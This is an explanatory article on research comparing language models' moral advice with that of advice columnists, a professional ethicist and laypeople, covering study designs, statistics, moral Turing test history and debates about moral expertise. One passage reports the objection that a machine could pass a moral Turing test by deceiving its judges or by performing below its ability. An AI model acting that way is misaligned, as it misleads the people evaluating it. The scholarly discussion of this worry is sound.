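# Language model moral advice compared with that of human experts and laypeople

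## What the studies compare and how they measure quality

Since 2023, psychologists, philosophers and business-school researchers have compared language models' answers to questions about right and wrong with people's answers to the same questions. Language models, such as ChatGPT, are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of writing and compose replies to what users type. The human answers came from students, members of the public, newspaper advice columnists and a professional ethicist. Raters who did not know the source of each answer have usually scored the model's at least as high as the human's. These scores are hard to interpret because raters may prefer an answer for its length or tone, or because the one it was compared with was weak, and the answer they prefer may still be wrong.

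### Judgments, justifications and advice

Suppose a beachgoer asks whether she may move strangers' unattended gear. A moral judgment is a verdict on whether moving it would be wrong. A justification is the reason for that verdict, such as that nobody can reserve a public beach with a towel. Advice is a recommendation about what to do, such as asking the neighbours, waiting half an hour and then moving the gear a few feet.

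Researchers who study moral judgments given without explanations tend to compare numbers, because raters can do little with a bare judgment except agree or disagree. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes one such study, in which Matthew Grizzard and his team compared the predictions of two OpenAI models with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. This kind of comparison measures how well a model predicts popular opinion, without anyone reading the model's reasoning.

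Some studies give raters written justifications to read. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed people short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money, is or is not wrong. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, split each response into a yes/no judgment and a free-text justification, and asked raters whether they agreed with each. The researchers averaged the two answers into an agreement score, so a rater who rejected the judgment but accepted the justification counted as half in agreement.

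Advice usually implies a judgment and offers some reasons, but it also proposes steps and addresses a person who may be upset. A model's good score for explaining why robbery is wrong is therefore weak evidence of how well it would advise someone who has discovered an affair. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, asked participants how useful each piece of advice was. They concede that participants judged the substance and the writing together.

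### The common design

In most studies that ask people to rate texts, the researchers first choose dilemmas. Aharoni and colleagues took ten short scenarios from earlier psychological research. Some involve harm, like the robbery, and others only a breach of convention, like wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Studies of advice use readers' letters to newspaper columns. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, drew five letters at random from each of ten columns. Meincke and colleagues used twenty letters from *The Ethicist*, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They chose only letters published after the release of GPT-4, the OpenAI model they were testing, to reduce the risk that Appiah's answers were in its training data.

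Raters judge the model's answers against human answers, which come from different sources. Aharoni and colleagues collected theirs from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course and kept the best passage for each scenario. Studies that use letters to advice columns can use the columnist's reply. Meincke and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that other researchers have used a representative sample of people. The source affects how to interpret a higher score for the model, because outscoring a student in an introductory course is easier than outscoring a philosopher who answers such letters in a national newspaper.

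The researchers then give the model the same questions. Aharoni and colleagues limited GPT-4's replies to 600 characters and kept the first one each time, so only the student texts had been selected for quality. Meincke and colleagues showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample, hoping to keep differences in style out of the comparison.

The researchers collect blind ratings, meaning that raters do not know who or what wrote each text. To hide the sources, they delete revealing phrases such as "I am a chatbot" and present the texts without names, in varied order. The studies differ in how much raters know about the possible sources. Aharoni and colleagues did not mention computers until participants had finished the questions about quality. Garcia and colleagues asked raters to guess the source of each response as well as to say whether they agreed with it, so their raters knew that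 some responses came from a machine.

Most studies recruit lay raters, people without special training in ethics, through paid-survey sites such as Prolific. A few add expert raters, such as philosophers or clergy. The questions raters answer vary widely. Howe and colleagues asked which answer was more balanced, complete, empathetic, helpful and "better". Aharoni and colleagues asked, among other things, which writer was more virtuous and which response the participant agreed with more.

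The researchers combine the raters' judgments across all dilemmas and test whether any difference is larger than chance would produce. If the model's answers are rated morally at least as good as the human's, the model passes the comparative moral Turing test, a variant of Alan Turing's test in which judges say whose answers are morally better.

### Ratings and choices

An absolute rating scores one text at a time, for example from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful). In a forced choice, the rater sees two texts and must pick one. Aharoni and colleagues showed two passages side by side but let participants answer "no preference". They scored a preference for the computer as −1, no preference as 0 and a preference for the human as +1, then added up the scores over the ten scenarios to give each participant a total between −10 and +10 on each question.

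Two answers can get the same average rating even when raters consistently prefer one in a forced choice. A rater might find both answers good and the model's slightly better, but give each a 5 on a seven-point scale because the gap is too small to justify an extra point. If she had to choose, she would pick the model's. If every rater did the same, the average ratings would be identical and the model would win 100% of the forced choices. This is more likely when scores bunch near the top of the scale, and most people find the answers from both *The Ethicist* and GPT-4 at least decent.

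Raters also use scales differently, so one person's 4 is another's 6. Direct comparison avoids this source of noise. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the effect outside ethics by having 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. On Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the experts reached 0.795 when they compared paintings in pairs and 0.697 when they scored them singly. But the pairwise data gave only an order, and ratings were needed to place the paintings on a scale from 1 to 5. Forced choices between pieces of advice have the same limitation. They don't show whether the rater thought both answers were excellent or both useless, or whether the rater only slightly preferred the winner.

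Seeing two texts together may also change what people attend to. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked lay participants about cancer programmes that traded survival against quality of life. Participants gave more weight to survival when they saw two programmes side by side than when they saw them one after another. Lemli and Landy suspect that this difference in presentation, rather than the response format itself, often caused the conflicts between ratings and choices found in earlier research. Similarly, a reader who sees two replies to the same letter can notice that one omits a consideration the other raises, an omission they might overlook if they read that reply alone.

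Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and choices for texts from a small early language model. The two disagreed in 58% of comparisons, mostly where the texts seemed close in quality. That figure counts a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement, so it overstates how often people reversed their preferences. Forced choice also has drawbacks. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), raters are more likely to favour a text for its length or position when they compare texts than when they score them.

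Meincke and colleagues used both formats on the same dilemmas, with different participants in each. On the seven-point scale, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who had to choose between the two picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. These results may conflict, depending on how the statistics are interpreted.

### Odds, effect sizes and clustering

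Suppose that 100 people each see two answers to a dilemma and 60 choose the model's. The odds of choosing the model are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An even split has odds of 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 1, or 1.5. If only 50 out of another 100 people choose the model when they know which answer is which, the odds ratio between the two groups is also 1.5. In both comparisons, people were 1.2 times as likely to choose the model, not 1.5 times, since 60% is 1.2 times 50%. With 100 independent choices, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is only just distinguishable from an even split.

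If raters instead score the answers from 1 to 7, the gap between model and human answers can be expressed as Cohen's d. This is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a d of 0.1 is a gap of 0.15 points, such as 5.15 for the model and 5.00 for the human, and a d of 0.5 is a gap of 0.75 points. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen model score will be higher than a randomly chosen human score about 53% of the time when d is 0.1 and about 64% of the time when d is 0.5. Even with the larger effect, the human score will be higher about 36% of the time.

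Meincke and colleagues equate a d of 0.16 with 0.26 of a point on their scale, which implies a spread close to the invented one. Their rating result was a d of 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.30). By the same arithmetic, a d of 0.30 would mean that the model's score is higher about 58% of the time. The forced-choice result of 57% (odds ratio 1.34, interval 1.01 to 1.79) is within that range. The "tie" on the scale is therefore a failure to detect a difference, which is weaker than evidence that there is none, and the two formats may not have disagreed.

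All this assumes that each judgment is a separate piece of evidence, but in most of these studies the judgments are what statisticians call clustered, because many come from the same person or concern the same reply. If 300 people each judge the same ten dilemmas, the researchers have 3,000 judgments but only 300 people and ten dilemmas. A person who scores generously will do so on all ten. And if the human writer's reply to one dilemma happens to be dull, 300 people will mark it down, but their low scores are evidence about only that reply.

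Variation between dilemmas can greatly widen the margin of error. If the model wins 60% of the 3,000 choices, a formula that treats them as independent gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. But if the model's share varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 15 points, ten dilemmas can estimate the average for dilemmas of that kind only to within about 11 points, or from 49% to 71%. Doubling the number of raters would hardly narrow that range. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes this point about brain-imaging experiments, in which researchers often rely on a handful of pictures or words even though they would never accept a sample of five people.

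The usual remedy is a mixed model with random intercepts. For ratings it has roughly this form:

score = baseline + effect of source + rater's offset + dilemma's offset + leftover noise

Each rater's offset accounts for how generous that person is in general, and each dilemma's offset accounts for how well answers to it score in general. The figure of interest is the remaining effect of source. For choices, the model has the same offsets but predicts the logarithm of the odds. Howe and colleagues had planned simple tests that treated every choice as independent. They later realised that several people had seen each letter, and reanalysed their first survey with an offset for each dilemma. Aharoni and colleagues totalled each participant's answers before testing them. This accounts for each person giving several answers but treats the ten scenarios as fixed, so their test supports conclusions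 about other raters more than about other scenarios.

The equation above has only random intercepts, so it assumes that the effect of source is the same for every dilemma. But a model might do well on family quarrels and badly on questions of money. Random slopes let the effect vary between dilemmas. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a paper on eye movements, warns that omitting them when the effect does vary produces too many false positives. The problem is smaller for forced choices, because each dilemma's offset already captures how far that dilemma favours the model.

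### Why most studies measure perceived quality

Unlike arithmetic, ethics has no agreed answer key for marking a model's responses. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned to advise doctors from a medical ethicist's verdicts. The program needed one definite answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks. Using one ethicist's answers as the key would only measure how closely a model's answers match that ethicist's.

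Almost everyone agrees on some moral questions, such as whether armed robbery is wrong, and advice can contain plain factual errors. But letters to advice columnists mostly raise questions on which sensible people disagree, so the studies ask readers to judge the answers. This measures perceived quality, or how good raters say a text is. Measuring whether the advice is correct by some standard other than raters' approval requires a different kind of study.

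Even researchers can easily confuse the quality of advice with people's opinion of it. In their methods, Meincke and colleagues define quality as the usefulness participants perceive in the advice and the preference they express for it. They later describe their pilot study of large language models (LLMs) as "having established that LLMs can provide high-quality ethical advice", which is true only under that definition.

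## Moral Turing tests and moral experts before language models, 2000 to 2022

The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, which compares a machine's morals with a person's, about two decades before any machine could write a convincing letter of advice. The proposal appeared in "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" (2000), a paper on how engineers might build machines that act morally. Aharoni and colleagues, who later adapted the test for GPT-4, date the paper to 2004, but *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* gives the correct year and notes that Allen returned to the theme with Wendell Wallach in 2009.

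### Testing without a theory

In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen recalled that he was no ethicist. He had worked mostly on animal cognition, had studied some computer science, and first wanted to know whether a computer could work out what Immanuel Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's ethics requires. Bentham held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, so a program that followed him would have to predict the effects of each act, which have no natural end. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, so a Kantian program would have to work out what the world would be like if everyone followed a given principle. Ethicists also disagree about which theory, if either, is right. A robot that lies to spare a patient distress might act well by Bentham's standard but badly by Kant's.

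Turing had met a similar obstacle in 1950, when people could not agree on what it means to think. He proposed a test that did not require a definition of thinking. An interrogator would exchange typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine would pass if the interrogator could not reliably tell which was which. Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested restricting the conversation to morality. If interrogators could identify the machine no better than chance, it would count as a moral agent by this criterion, and engineers would not have to wait for ethicists to agree.

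The three philosophers saw that an agent could do well on such a test just by talking well about morality. Someone who lies and steals may still discuss honesty fluently, and followers of Bentham care more about what an agent does than about how well it explains itself. The philosophers therefore described another version, in which judges read paired descriptions of real actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all clues to the agent's identity removed.

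But judges might recognise the machine because it behaved better than the human, and it would then fail the test. If it returned every lost wallet with the cash still inside, for example, they could identify it by its reliability. To avoid this problem, Allen and his co-authors proposed the comparative moral Turing test, in which judges say which of the two agents acted less morally. The machine passes if they do not pick it more often than the human. Its inventors introduced this test to shift attention from words to conduct, but studies of language models have mostly applied it to written answers.

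The comparison between machines and humans is fair only if judges don't know which is which, because people hold the two to different standards. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) used a dilemma in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save four. Participants blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting.

Allen, Varner and Zinser doubted that passing even the comparative test would be enough. In a hundred pairs of actions, a machine could act better than the human in sixty and still do something appalling in a few of the others. A stricter rule could require that it never do worse than the human in any pair, but people often behave badly, and a machine that only matches them will too. The authors thought that human-like lapses might be unacceptable in machines, and that moral perfection might require more calculation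 than any computer can do.

Judges also rely on their own moral views when they compare the agents. A judge who follows Bentham and one who follows Kant may disagree about which agent acted worse, which is the kind of disagreement the test was meant to bypass.

### Objections to imitation

Johansson (2010), in *The Functional Morality of Robots*, wanted to do more with the test than its inventors had. She argued that people should hold a robot morally responsible for its actions if it passes, because we decide whether other humans are moral agents by looking at their behaviour and listening to their reasons, and we should use the same criteria for robots.

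Gerdes and Øhrstrøm were favourable but more cautious in *Preliminary Reflections on a Moral Turing* (2013) and a 2015 journal article. They asked whether it matters that the test ignores a machine's inner life, and whether the test could at least guide designers. In the 2015 article they sketched a logic of obligation and time that a program could use to derive what it ought to do from a formal description of a situation and some general moral rules. They expected such a program to pass only within a narrow domain, because no description can include everything relevant. A judge could probably always find a case outside that domain that the program would fail.

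*Passing the Moral Turing Test* (2020) proposed that machines learn instead of following preset rules. In a simple simulated world, an agent would learn from rewards how to trade off profit against fair dealing.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, rejected all moral Turing tests, including those based on actions, because they objected to imitation as a standard. A machine that only has to resemble a person can pass by deceiving the judges or by reasoning that would look inadequate if examined. It can also pass while doing worse than it could. For example, a rescue robot that could search a collapsed building in ten minutes would deserve no credit for matching a person who takes an hour. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* attributes to Arnold and Scheutz the further view that morality requires autonomy, which successful imitation cannot establish.

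Arnold and Scheutz propose replacing the moral Turing test with verification. Designers would build systems whose reasoning other people can inspect, and would show that this reasoning reliably predicts what the system will do. Users could then hold a system and its designers to account for both its decisions and how it reaches them.

Johansson's comparison with humans partly answers this objection, since people don't inspect their neighbours' reasoning either. But deception is a greater worry with a machine, because engineers can build it to pass the test and keep adjusting it until judges approve. Verification can also be hard to carry out. It suits a program whose designers wrote down its rules, such as the one Gerdes and Øhrstrøm imagined, better than a program that learns its behaviour from examples.

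Gonzalo Génova and two colleagues also objected to imitation. *A Lesson From AI* (Wright, 2022) summarises their warning against treating ethics as something neatly packaged. If a machine learns ethics by copying people, it may also copy their prejudices. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot responded in 2024, and Bohn replied in 2025.

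### Whether there are moral experts

A comparative test compares a machine with a human. Choosing an expert as the human makes the test harder only if some people are better than others at moral questions, as some are better at chess or at diagnosing disease.

Many twentieth-century philosophers did not claim to be moral experts. C. D. Broad wrote that telling people what they ought to do is not part of a moral philosopher's job. Peter Singer disagreed in "Moral Experts" (1972). He argued that working out what to do requires accurate information, clear concepts, sound argument, some protection against one's own biases, and time. Philosophers have practice in argument, they have studied moral concepts, and their jobs let them think about these questions all day. Singer concluded that it would be surprising if they were not generally better than other people at reaching sound moral conclusions.

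Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested part of this claim in "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012) by giving philosophers and non-philosophers the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order should not affect a careful reasoner, but it swayed philosophers, including specialists in ethics, about as much as non-philosophers. This is evidence against one part of Singer's case, that training protects philosophers from irrelevant influences, but weaker evidence about how well they handle a problem they have studied for months.

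Even if moral experts exist, other people have to identify them. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record by comparing each forecast with the next day's weather. Sarah McGrath, in "Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism" (2011), argued that we have no comparable independent check on moral advisers. We have to judge an adviser's record using our own moral judgment, which is what we hoped to improve on.

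McGrath had already examined a related puzzle in "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference" (2009). It seems sensible to believe that a train leaves at noon because a friend said so, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong merely because a friend said so, when one already knows the facts about farming and nutrition. The puzzle is why this difference should exist if moral questions have true answers.

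Alison Hills offered an explanation in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). In her example, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend whether eating meat is wrong and accepts the answer without further thought. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but argues that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as buying leather shoes. Hills thinks this is a serious loss because good people act for the right reasons, and Eleanor has only her friend's word. Hills does not object to people using advice to help them think for themselves.

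Other philosophers defend deference. Karen Jones, in "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), described a man who is bad at noticing sexism and learns to trust the women he lives with to recognise it. If he insisted on seeing everything for himself, he would go on misjudging people.

These disagreements affect what it means for a model to outscore an ethicist such as Appiah. If Singer is right, Appiah has skills that most lay raters lack, and raters who prefer the model's reply may have missed what is good about his. If there are no moral experts, the model has only outscored an accomplished columnist. Concluding that a machine has surpassed a moral expert requires assuming that the ethicist is better at ethics than the raters, and that the raters can still tell when someone has done better than the ethicist. Both assumptions could be true, since people can often recognise a good argument they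 could not have produced, but the ratings cannot establish either one.

### One ethicist's answers as the standard

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen faced this problem in practice in 2006, when they built the medical advice program MedEthEx. The program dealt with one dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The developers scored each option from −2 to +2 for how far it respected the patient's autonomy, avoided harm and did good.

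In one type of case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because a relative once died after taking medicine. His fear makes the decision less than fully autonomous, and accepting it could kill him, so the health worker should try again to persuade him. MedEthEx was given the answers to four cases and derived a general rule from them. A health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or forgo a great benefit. The scoring scheme allowed eighteen cases, and the developers considered the rule's answers to the other fourteen correct.

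This score was perfect only by the developers' own standard. An ethicist who gave autonomy more weight might accept even a frightened patient's refusal, and the program could have learned a different rule from her answers. The numbers also depend on moral judgments, since someone had to decide how far fear reduces a patient's autonomy.

### What psychologists thought the public wanted

By the late 2010s psychologists had evidence that people did not want machines making moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies of Americans and Canadians recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In a typical study, about 240 people read a short scenario in which either a human or a computer had to make a serious decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or computer to decide.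 Participants knew whether they were judging a human or a computer and read no moral reasoning from either, so their ratings reflected whether they thought it should decide more than how well it reasoned.

| Decision | Computer decides | Human decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
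| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |

These differences are large, with a Cohen's d between 0.62 and 1.61, and they remained when the outcome was good. A computer that chose surgery for a child who survived scored slightly lower than a doctor who made the same choice for a child who died, though these scores come from separate studies with somewhat different descriptions.

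Bigman and Gray explained the aversion partly by people's belief that machines lack minds. In the parole study, participants rated the computer's capacity to feel at 1.20 out of 5, against 3.70 for a human committee. Ratings of the ability to think and plan were closer, at 2.73 and 3.88. Both differences statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability. When a computer spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions, participants credited it with more feeling but did not find its decision significantly more acceptable (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with apparent feelings also unsettled people.

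When a doctor and a computer each had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer to decide about the surgery. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose the computer. But a higher success rate made no significant difference among other participants, who each scored just one decision-maker and so could not compare the two.

Bigman and Gray studied only decisions with grave consequences for other people, and they did not test whether people object as strongly to machines making non-moral decisions. They also found that people were more tolerant of machines that advise than of machines that decide. In a small study whose results they call relatively inconclusive, 100 people chose who should decide about the child's surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 a doctor who would first hear the computer's recommendation.

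## ChatGPT and GPT-4 against professional advice columnists, 2023

Bigman and Gray's participants, who said that computers should not make moral decisions, had not read any moral advice from a computer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year two groups of researchers had shown people its replies to readers' letters alongside newspaper columnists' replies. Howe and colleagues, in Australia, took letters about all kinds of problems from ten columns, while Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, took theirs only from *The Ethicist*. Both groups tested GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so their results apply to the models of 2023.

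### Fifty letters from ten columns

Howe and colleagues were mainly interested in empathy. In earlier studies, raters preferred chatbots' answers to patients' online questions over doctors' answers. But the doctors wrote only about 50 words each, mostly medical information, and hardly tried to be warm. Columnists who answer unhappy readers have more reason to be warm.

Only one of the ten columns, *The Ethicist*, is devoted to ethics. It supplied five of the fifty letters, and about eight people judged each letter, so about forty judgments concerned letters to *The Ethicist*. *Ask a Manager* covers work problems and *Miss Manners* covers etiquette. The other seven, among them *Dear Abby* and *Dear Prudence*, mix family quarrels, romance and awkward social situations, some of which raise moral questions about honesty or fairness. Howe and colleagues didn't separate moral letters from non-moral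 ones or report results for each column. The study is mostly evidence about personal advice, though Meincke and colleagues later cited it as evidence about "ethical advice".

One letter came from a marine biologist who studied dolphins in California. She had fallen in love with a man who was moving to the Rocky Mountains, and she thought a long-distance relationship would be irrational. This is a personal problem more than a moral one, since neither staying with him nor leaving him would wrong anyone. Howe (2023) printed both replies in *Move over, agony aunt*. GPT-4 called her situation "incredibly challenging", suggested looking for a coastal town near mountains, and said that the couple might otherwise have to put their careers first. The columnist began "What the hell are you talking about?" and told her to try six months of long distance.

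Howe and colleagues describe their columnists as trying to be empathetic, but this one was also trying to be funny. A columnist writes for thousands of readers besides the letter writer, and many of them read the column for entertainment. GPT-4 is bound to look more balanced and empathetic next to a reply written partly to entertain. But the columnist's advice was more definite, and the biologist might have found it more useful.

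The researchers collected GPT-4's replies on 14 June 2023. They opened a new chat for each letter, asked the model to respond to the question, and kept its first reply. They did not ask it to be empathetic. Each participant, recruited through Mechanical Turk, read one letter with both replies and chose between them on five questions. The researchers had preregistered the survey, filing their plan publicly in advance. They wanted about 400 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference. They recruited 404 and got usable answers from 402.

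### Results with and without a word limit

On each of the five questions, most participants preferred ChatGPT's reply. Howe and colleagues show the percentages only in a chart. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported them as about 70% to 85%, and Howe gave the figure as "about three-quarters" of participants.

ChatGPT's replies were also twice as long as the columnists', averaging 281 words against 142. The researchers therefore ran a second survey with the same letters. Howe (2023) registered the plan as *ChatGPT Survey 2* on 5 August, before collecting any data. This time the prompt told ChatGPT to use fewer words than the columnist had used for that letter. It did not always do so, but its replies averaged 143 words. The researchers recruited 401 new participants and could use the answers of 400.

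The percentages for the second survey can be recovered from its published test statistics. For an either/or question put to 400 people, the statistic *t* measures how far the result is from an even split, and

share choosing ChatGPT = 50% + 50% × *t* / √(399 + *t*²)

For the question of which answer was better, *t* was 10.2, which gives 73%. The formula also gives 84.5% for a result the researchers report as 85%, so it appears to work. It is less accurate for the first survey, in which they used a mixed model with an offset for each dilemma. It gives 75% for a result they report as 77% in that survey, so the figures in the first column below are probably a little low.

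| Which answer was more… | First survey, no word limit | Second survey, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about 79% | 75% |
| Complete | about 81% | 77% |
| Empathetic | about 76% | 69% |
| Helpful | about 78% | 74% |
| "Better" overall | about 77% | 73% |

ChatGPT's share fell by roughly four to seven points when its replies were shorter. With two samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points, and only the fall in empathy exceeds that, barely. Empathy may have fallen most because a writer with limited space can cut sympathy more easily than advice. Length explains little of ChatGPT's lead in this study, and other features of its writing may explain more.

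The results in the five rows are not independent, because each participant answered all five questions about the same two texts, and someone who likes a reply will tend to call it balanced, complete and helpful as well.

### Most participants still wanted a human adviser

After the five questions, the researchers revealed that a computer had written one of the replies and asked which one. Judging only from the writing, 54% of participants guessed correctly in the first survey and 49% in the second, neither reliably different from chance. However, people seem able to prefer a machine's advice even when they recognise it. In experiments on advice about well-being, *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that participants identified language models' replies as AI more readily than human ones, and still preferred them.

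Howe and colleagues then asked participants to imagine writing in about a social dilemma of their own. Most wanted a human rather than a computer to write the reply (77% in the first survey and 85% in the second).

In the second survey, 73% of participants thought ChatGPT's reply was better and 85% wanted a human adviser, so at least 57% did both. These answers are consistent, because participants did not know which reply was ChatGPT's. The question also did not say who the human would be, so someone might reasonably picture a wise friend. Howe suggests that people want an adviser who can feel, and that they think machines can't. He and his colleagues also thought participants might have been more willing to consult ChatGPT if they had learned which reply it wrote. Meincke and colleagues later tested this in a separate experiment.

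### Twenty letters to *The Ethicist*

The Wharton researchers Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) used a more clearly moral set of questions in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, a white paper issued that October. They took the twenty letters that *The Ethicist* had published from May to August. One writer wondered whether to warn a 100-year-old woman that she was about to lose her lifelong home. Another had a friend who mistreated her nannies, and a third had seen a parent abuse a sibling years earlier and did not know whether to say so. A few letters were more personal than moral, such as one from a woman whose husband would not discuss retirement. The study passed peer review much later and became the pilot study in the 2026 paper by Meincke and colleagues.

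Terwiesch and Meincke used a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021, too early to include Appiah's answers to these letters. They still thought it highly likely that GPT-4 had trained on his earlier columns, from which it could have learned some of his views as well as his style. In Howe and colleagues' study, some of the letters dated from 2019, and the columnists' answers to them may well have been in the model's training data.

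The researchers told GPT-4 that it was an ethicist who usually wrote three or four long paragraphs in the first person. They included a sample of Appiah's writing without the letter he was answering. In the sample, he cited a scholar of Judaism on inheritance and asked whether parents who planned to disinherit any child who married outside the faith were using coercion. The researchers revised the prompt many times until GPT-4's replies had the right length and format, but say they did not assess the content of the answers while doing so. GPT-4 then wrote one reply to each letter. Its replies averaged 323 words, and Appiah's averaged 343.

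In a 2023 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, Meincke said that he and his colleagues had tried to stop GPT-4 from mimicking Appiah and had not given it any of his previous responses. The second claim is wrong, because the prompt printed in the white paper includes a reply by Appiah.

GPT-4 matched Appiah's format better than his way of thinking, at least in the one reply the white paper reproduces. A man had hidden a trust fund income of $25,000 a month from his spouse, a doctor who worked long hours. GPT-4 told him that trust is the foundation of a relationship, that money does not buy love, and that it applauded his move towards honesty. Its best point was that the doctor might have chosen to work less if they had known about the money. It leaned towards him telling the doctor the truth, without quite saying that he must.

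### A near-tie on the seven-point scale

Terwiesch and Meincke recruited 18 experts, a class of Wharton MBA students and 100 people through Prolific. Most of the Prolific participants had a four-year degree, and about a third used ChatGPT regularly. The students were in a course Terwiesch taught, and took part voluntarily and anonymously. Raters imagined that they had written each letter, then either scored single replies for usefulness or chose between two. The researchers did not tell them that a machine had written some of the replies.

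Appiah and GPT-4 received almost identical average scores. Prolific participants gave Appiah 5.05 out of 7 and GPT-4 5.06, the MBA students gave them 4.27 and 4.21, and the experts gave them 4.94 and 4.92. Meincke and colleagues combined the three groups in a mixed model and estimated that GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48.

By the usual standard, this interval rules out an advantage for Appiah of more than 0.26 points, about a quarter of one step on the scale, but not a smaller advantage or an advantage for GPT-4 of nearly half a point. The data support only the claim that any advantage for Appiah was small on average across these raters, which is weaker than Terwiesch and Meincke's statement that people found the two kinds of advice equally useful.

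Careless raters could also produce a tie, because random scores average out to the same number for both writers. Terwiesch and Meincke raised this objection themselves. They replied that the Prolific participants, whom a critic would suspect first, had shown a clear preference when they had to choose. They also doubted that leading academics and clergy who were paid for their work would answer at random.

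### Forced choices by group

The 57% of forced choices that went to GPT-4 came from all three groups of raters together. Meincke and colleagues report the result for each group as an odds ratio, which is easier to understand as a percentage. For the experts it was 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 3.00. Because the comparison is with an even split, these numbers are simply the odds that an expert chose GPT-4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them into a share:

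- best estimate: 1.23 / 2.23 = 55%
- lower limit: 0.51 / 1.51 = 34%
- upper limit: 3.00 / 4.00 = 75%

The same arithmetic gives the ranges for the other groups.

| Raters | Choices made | Chose GPT-4 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific participants | 517 | 59.6% | 53% to 68% |
| MBA students | 263 | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| Experts | 110 | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |
| All | 890 | 57% | 50% to 64% |

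(Meincke and colleagues give 0.95 as the lower limit of the students' odds ratio. That does not fit the regression coefficient printed beside it, which implies 0.75 and so the 43% in the table.)

Only the Prolific participants, taken separately, had a statistically significant preference. In the white paper's abstract, Terwiesch and Meincke contrast them with the students and the experts, who had none. But the groups' ranges overlap a great deal, and the eight-point gap between the Prolific participants and the students could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that people with more training are harder to win over. The experts also chose GPT-4 slightly more often than the students did. The lay preference may be weaker than 59.6%. In a larger experiment that Meincke and colleagues ran later with the same letters, laypeople who did not know the sources chose GPT-4 only 53.7%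 of the time.

These preferences are much weaker than the one Howe and colleagues found. Even when the replies were of similar length, 74% of their participants thought ChatGPT's was more helpful. Appiah may be harder to beat than the average columnist because he answers at length and argues his points. GPT-4 may also write less appealingly when it imitates him. The two studies used different letters, prompts and participants, so their results don't show which difference mattered.

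### What raters may have rewarded

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that such ratings reveal much about Appiah's advice. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he argued that a rater who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. He called it "wrongheaded" to treat the average judgment of casual online raters as more reliable than Appiah's.

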